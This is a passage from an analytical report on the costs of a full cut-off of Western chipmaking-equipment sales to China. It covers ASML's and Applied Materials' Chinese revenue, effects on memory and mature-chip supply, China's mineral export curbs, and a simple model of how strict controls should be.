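Long-run data also suggest that the trend began before the controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. The share of phrases found in Chinese papers grew from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025 and passed the American share in 2021, a year before the broad chip controls. Semiconductors followed the same pattern. A shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor used a particular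 paper, but the rise began too early and covers too many fields for export controls to have started it.

Further controls would therefore probably affect the two kinds of machine differently. If Chinese fabs lost access to more American deposition tools, Naura and Piotech could take many of the orders, and the added experience would improve their machines. A ban on immersion scanners would send Aishengna more orders than it could fill. Aishengna already has willing customers and state money, but the supply of precision parts limits its output. More demand would increase that supply only slowly, as Chinese companies learned to make the parts.

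## What would a full cut-off cost each side?

In a full cut-off, ASML would lose about a fifth of its sales, Applied Materials about a quarter, and Chinese chipmakers most of their supply of new machines. ASML and Applied Materials could pay for their research without Chinese customers while the AI boom lasts, but in a weaker market they would lose most of their profit. Buyers of ordinary chips and memory would probably pay more, and Beijing could hold back minerals that chipmakers need.

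### China's share of the toolmakers' sales

News reports put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at either 29% or 33%, depending on whether they include service and upgrades. The 33% is a share of system sales alone, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. ASML (2025) reports system sales of €24.5 billion in its annual report, so Chinese buyers spent about €8.1 billion on machines. With service and upgrades, ASML's sales in China were €9.5 billion, or 29% of its €32.7 billion total.

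Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) applied the 33% to total sales, which gives €10.8 billion, about €1.3 billion too high.

| ASML's sales, € billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.3 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| United States | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| All other countries | 17.2 | 13.5 | 19.1 |
| Total | 27.6 | 28.3 | 32.7 |
| China's share | 26% | 36% | 29% |

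ASML assigns each sale to the country where the customer's plant stands, so the Chinese figures include machines for Samsung and SK Hynix.

ASML expects about 20% of its forecast €44–45 billion in 2026 sales to come from China, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). That would be about €9 billion. But Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026) reports that Roger Dassen, the finance chief, applied the 20% to system sales alone, which would put the total from China closer to €8 billion. Either way, ASML's Chinese sales would be 6–15% lower than in 2025, a much smaller drop than the fall in China's share suggests, because the share shrank mainly as customers elsewhere bought far more.

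Chinese demand may also recover. China's share of ASML's system sales was 23% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bakolia, 2026, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). Dassen expects Chinese demand to stay strong in 2027 and beyond. ASML has underestimated it before, when it forecast in July 2025 that China's share would be about 25% that year.

Applied Materials had sales of $2.64 billion in China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, The Straits Times reported. China's share of its revenue fell from 29% to 25% in a year, although sales there rose by about 35%. The share had been nearly 40% in earlier years, according to The Sunday Guardian's *Applied Materials sees weaker China spending in 2026 on tighter US curbs* (2025).

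Applied Materials expected a restriction narrower than a full cut-off, the rule extending the Entity List to majority-owned companies, to reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million. Washington later suspended the rule. The expected loss was less than 2% of the $34.45 billion in revenue that Applied went on to earn that year (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*).

### What the loss estimates measure

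Estimates of what ASML could lose range from about $1 billion a year to $9 billion, both from IO+. Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* reports an estimate between the two from JPMorgan analysts.

| Estimate | What it measures | Comparison with ASML's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $1–1.5 billion a year | Service on machines already in China | Service and upgrades there brought in about €1.4 billion ($1.6 billion) in 2025 |
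| Up to $9 billion a year | All sales in China, including new machines | Roughly what ASML expects to sell there in 2026 |
| About 10% of revenue in 2028 | Shortfall under the MATCH Act, compared with earlier forecasts | Well below China's whole share of sales |

In JPMorgan's worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing advanced machines in China and about a third of the demand for advanced equipment there. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan instead calls the equipment "less advanced". Either description could fit immersion scanners, the best machines Chinese fabs can buy but less advanced than EUV.

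Those losses come to about €3.4 billion, or 10% of the total, when applied to ASML's 2025 sales, but only about 7% when applied to the 2026 forecast. JPMorgan therefore probably expects China's share to recover by 2028, or has counted other losses too. The bank still advised clients to buy ASML shares.

JPMorgan's estimate is too low for a full cut-off because it assumes that two-thirds of Chinese demand for this equipment would remain. A full cut-off would also stop sales to existing foreign-owned fabs, which the MATCH Act would exempt, and sales of dry scanners, which it wouldn't automatically cover.

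After a full cut-off, ASML could sell some of the machines meant for China to other customers. It expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, so chipmakers in Taiwan or South Korea could buy some of the immersion scanners. Dry scanners would be harder to sell elsewhere. In ASML's *Financial performance*, Dassen writes that mainstream business outside China remained weak in 2025. ASML also couldn't replace its Chinese service contracts, because they cover machines already installed in Chinese fabs.

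### Do Chinese sales pay for research?

Critics of the MATCH Act argue, as does the Hindustan Times, that Chinese customers help fund the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. If so, a cut-off could weaken the companies it is partly meant to protect.

Applied's latest results don't support the argument, at least for now. Its quarterly revenue rose from $6.80 billion to $10.41 billion in a year, according to RTTNews' *Applied Materials Q4 Profit Jumps 43%* (2026). Without any sales in China, its revenue would still have been 14% higher than a year earlier.

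Applied Materials' profit would also have grown without its Chinese sales. Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* (2026) gives an adjusted operating profit of $3.68 billion, after $1.59 billion of operating expenses, including research. If Chinese sales earned the company's average gross margin of 50.6%, losing them would have cut profit by about $1.3 billion. The remaining $2.3 billion would still have exceeded the $1.95 billion of a year earlier.

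Applied could also fill some of the gap with other orders. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said demand for advanced chips "remains much higher than supply" and customers constantly ask for earlier delivery, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMAT CEO Says Chip Demand Robust, Adds ‘Multiyear’ Fab Investments Are Needed*. He expects spending on wafer-processing machines to rise by more than 30% in 2027.

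ASML could have paid for its research in 2025 without its Chinese sales. At its average gross margin of 52.8%, those sales brought in about €5.0 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the €4.7 billion it spent on research. But ASML had €11.3 billion of operating profit left after research spending, so it would still have had about €6.3 billion without China. It also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year, and its board could cut those payments first to protect research.

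A better argument is that companies choose research projects by what they expect to earn from them, so losing a large market makes some projects less attractive. Losing all its Chinese revenue would cut ASML's research budget by about €1.4 billion if the budget stayed at 14.4% of sales, as in 2025. The actual cut could differ, because the budget doesn't follow sales that closely, and in 2025 it grew by 9.2% while sales grew by 15.6%.

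A cut-off would also hurt ASML's DUV research more than its EUV research. Chinese fabs can't buy EUV scanners, so losing them as customers wouldn't change what ASML earns from EUV research, but they took about 70% of its immersion DUV scanners in 2024.

### When the boom ends

Chipmakers' spending on equipment rises and falls, and Chinese orders have recently helped offset the falls. ASML's sales outside China fell by 11% in 2024, and its sales in Taiwan fell by almost half, from €8.1 billion to €4.4 billion. Its sales in China rose by €2.9 billion, so its total sales still grew by 2.6%.

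Without Chinese sales that year, ASML's operating profit would have been about €3.8 billion instead of €9.0 billion, assuming those sales earned average margins and ASML didn't cut costs. The €3.8 billion is what would have remained after €4.3 billion of research spending, so ASML could still have paid for its research.

Applied would have had less room to absorb the loss of its Chinese sales. In the quarter to October 2025, it earned an adjusted operating profit of $1.95 billion on sales of $6.80 billion. If China had provided 40% of those sales, close to its share in earlier years, losing them would have reduced the profit to about $0.6 billion. Managers might well cut research if profits fell that far.

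Toolmakers are also expanding to meet current demand. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% for 2028 and is looking for ways to increase it further. If Washington closed the Chinese market in 2027, ASML might see little effect until the boom ended, possibly several years later, when it would have larger factories and fewer customers for their output.

### Mature chips and memory

A ban on new machines would tighten supplies of mature chips gradually, because existing Chinese fabs would keep running. Chinese fabs make about two-thirds of 28 nm chips. If demand for those chips grew by 6% a year and Chinese fabs couldn't expand, fabs elsewhere would have to raise their output by about 18% in the first year to keep up. They could do so with enough investment, but companies have been reluctant to build such fabs while Chinese competitors keep prices low.

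A sudden loss of supply would be much worse, even for simple chips. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic transistors and diodes, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Within weeks Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. The chips cost a few cents each, but carmakers couldn't quickly approve replacements from other suppliers.

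Memory makers are already short of capacity. Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* cites Chinese customs data showing that the value of China's chip exports rose by 103.9% in the first eight months of 2026, to $256.75 billion, while the average price per chip rose by 95.8%. The number of chips exported therefore grew by only about 4%. The data cover every type of chip and include exports by foreign companies, but they fit the reports of soaring memory prices.

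Buyers hope new Chinese memory fabs will bring prices down. CXMT and YMTC could use their stockpiled scanners for a few years, but a full cut-off would slow them sooner because their new lines also need deliveries of other foreign machines.

YMTC ships about 16% of the world's NAND capacity, so a service ban that cut its output by a quarter would reduce world supply by about 4%. Memory prices usually change by a larger percentage than supply because buyers can't easily do without memory. Assuming each 1% of lost supply raised prices by 3%, NAND would cost about 12% more, which could affect everyone who buys a phone or laptop.

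The shortage would be far larger if a cut-off included foreign-owned fabs in China. By common industry estimates, Samsung makes around 40% of its NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. The MATCH Act exempts these plants because cutting them off would mostly hurt South Korea and buyers outside China.

Some American chipmakers would gain from a full cut-off. Micron would sell its memory at higher prices, and Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries would face less Chinese competition in mature chips. Carmakers, electronics companies and their customers would bear the cost.

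### What Chinese chipmakers would lose

China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, and the research firm Jiwei estimates that Chinese suppliers won about 23% of that. A full cut-off would have removed about $38 billion of machines that year. Even if Chinese toolmakers had doubled their output, Chinese fabs could have bought less than half the equipment they did.

Fabs also can't substitute one type of machine for another. A new line with Chinese etching and deposition tools but no immersion scanners can't make 28 nm chips, and Shanghai Aishengna plans to build only about 20 such scanners in 2027. Once fabs had used up their stored scanners, a shortage of new ones would leave other machines idle.

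China's loss would grow as installed machines wore out and demand moved to chips that Chinese fabs couldn't make. At the early 2026 rate, China exports about $385 billion of chips a year. Losing a tenth of that would cost it about $38 billion, roughly what it spends on foreign equipment in a year. The comparison is rough because many of the exports come from foreign-owned plants or contain chips that China only packages.

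### Gallium, germanium, antimony and rare earths

China has already restricted mineral exports in response to American chip rules. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington's third round of equipment controls, China banned exports of all three to the United States. It added licence requirements for seven rare earth metals in April 2025 and announced a much wider rule that October. The supply shares in the table are approximate.

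| Mineral | Use in chips or chipmaking | China's share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Gallium nitride and gallium arsenide chips for chargers, radios and radar | About 99% of primary metal |
| Germanium | Silicon-germanium in transistors; also optical fibre and infrared lenses | About 60% of refined metal |
| Antimony | Doping of some silicon wafers; flame retardant in chip packages | About half of mined metal |
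| Neodymium, dysprosium, terbium | Strong magnets in scanner stages, pumps and wafer robots | Most refining and magnet-making |
| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of plasma chambers | Nearly all refining |

A gallium ban would mainly hurt makers of power and radio chips, because fabs that make logic or memory on silicon use hardly any gallium.

Advanced logic fabs use only tiny amounts of germanium. A silicon-germanium film 50 nm thick, in which three of every ten atoms are germanium, contains about 6 milligrams of germanium on a 300 mm wafer. Even if the deposition tool wasted 95% of the germanium it used, a million wafers would need only about 130 kg, while the world refines well over 100 tonnes a year. Chipmakers could outbid almost anyone for that amount, so a germanium ban would hurt makers of fibre and night-vision equipment more than chipmakers.

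Rare earths are a greater danger because toolmakers need them and have few sources outside China. ASML can't build a scanner without strong rare-earth magnets for its stages, and Applied and Lam need yttrium for parts that wear out in their customers' chambers. A long interruption could delay new machines for Intel or Micron and spare parts for the ones they already own.

*Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions on the U.S. Economy* (US Geological Survey, 2024) estimates that a complete ban on both metals would cut American output by $3.4 billion a year, with makers of semiconductor devices bearing more than 40% of the loss. That is a small fraction of the economy, but the estimate excludes rare earths. Real bans have also let some material through. After the December 2024 ban, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, which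 suggests that traders rerouted Chinese material.

Under the trade truce, China suspended the ban on the three minerals and the October 2025 rare earth rule, but kept its licensing system. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, when the American suspension of the affiliates rule also ends. If the president signs the defence bill in December with the MATCH Act included, Beijing will have only weeks to decide whether to extend the truce. Beijing has threatened to retaliate, and IO+ reports that it adopted decrees this year with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

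A full cut-off would also remove one of Beijing's reasons to keep exporting magnets. As long as Chinese fabs can buy scanners from ASML, a magnet shortage at its Veldhoven plant delays their orders. If they could no longer buy any, China would lose much less by halting magnet exports.

### Studies of earlier controls

The best direct evidence on American suppliers comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. It compares American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls with companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers cut ties with the restricted customers and with other Chinese companies that Washington hadn't targeted. They didn't make up the loss by finding new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their shares lost about $130 billion in total, and their profitability,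 bank borrowing and employment fell.

The study is useful because it measures what happened, but its $130 billion figure reflects what investors expected shortly after each announcement. Applied's shares have risen about 48% in 2026 despite controls far stricter than most in the study. An unrelated boom can hide such losses, and the company might be worth even more with full access to China.

Industry forecasts are larger and harder to test. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that American chip companies would lose 37% of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share if Washington completely banned sales of American chips to China. It assumed that Chinese customers would find other suppliers and that American companies would then cut research. Washington never imposed such a ban, and demand for AI chips has since raised American chip companies' revenue far above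 its 2020 level.

In 2021 the same firm and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby, estimated that giving every major region its own complete supply chain would require at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. The association had an interest in a high figure. The scenario is also much more extreme than a split between the United States and China, in which American fabs would keep their Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers.

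In 2021, economists at the International Monetary Fund used a model of the world economy to estimate that a split into rival technology blocs could reduce many countries' output by around 5%, partly because ideas would spread more slowly between blocs. That figure covers all high technology and can't be reliably scaled down to chipmaking machines.

### How strict should a control be?

A simple model shows why governments might prefer different levels of strictness even if they agree on the facts. Suppose a government blocks a share s of its toolmakers' sales to China, from 0 (free trade) to 1 (a full ban). Free trade would earn the country a profit of p a year, and a full ban would bring a security benefit worth b a year. China will be able to replace the machines after T years under free trade, but c years sooner under a full ban, because the ban gives Chinese toolmakers customers and money.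 After that, the country gets neither the profit nor the benefit.

The total value of the policy is the yearly value times the number of years it lasts:

value = [p + (b − p)s] × (T − cs)

If b is larger than p, the value is greatest when

s = T/(2c) − p/(2(b − p))

A result above 1 means a full ban is best, and a result below 0 means no control is worthwhile.

Under this formula, a full ban is the best policy only if it shortens China's wait by half or less, however large the security benefit. If a ban would cut the wait from ten years to four (T = 10, c = 6), even a government that ignored the lost profit should block only about 83% of sales. If a ban would cut the wait only to seven years, that government should block all sales.

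The case for stricter controls is stronger for immersion scanners than for ordinary deposition tools, because extra orders would speed up the progress of Chinese scanner makers much less than that of the deposition toolmakers Naura and Piotech. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that losing access to its tools would give China more motivation but that it would still have "a very, very long way to go".

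The model also helps explain the dispute between Washington and The Hague. No American company makes scanners for volume production, so the United States loses little direct profit from a ban on them, and its p is close to zero. With T at 10 and c at 6, the United States would block 83% of sales. If the Dutch government put the security benefit at only twice the profit ASML would lose, it would block about 33%.

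The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out retaliation, rival suppliers and the possibility that China never catches up. It also weights every year equally. A government that expects the next few years to decide a military contest in artificial intelligence should give those years more weight, which strengthens the case for stricter controls even if China then replaces the machines sooner.
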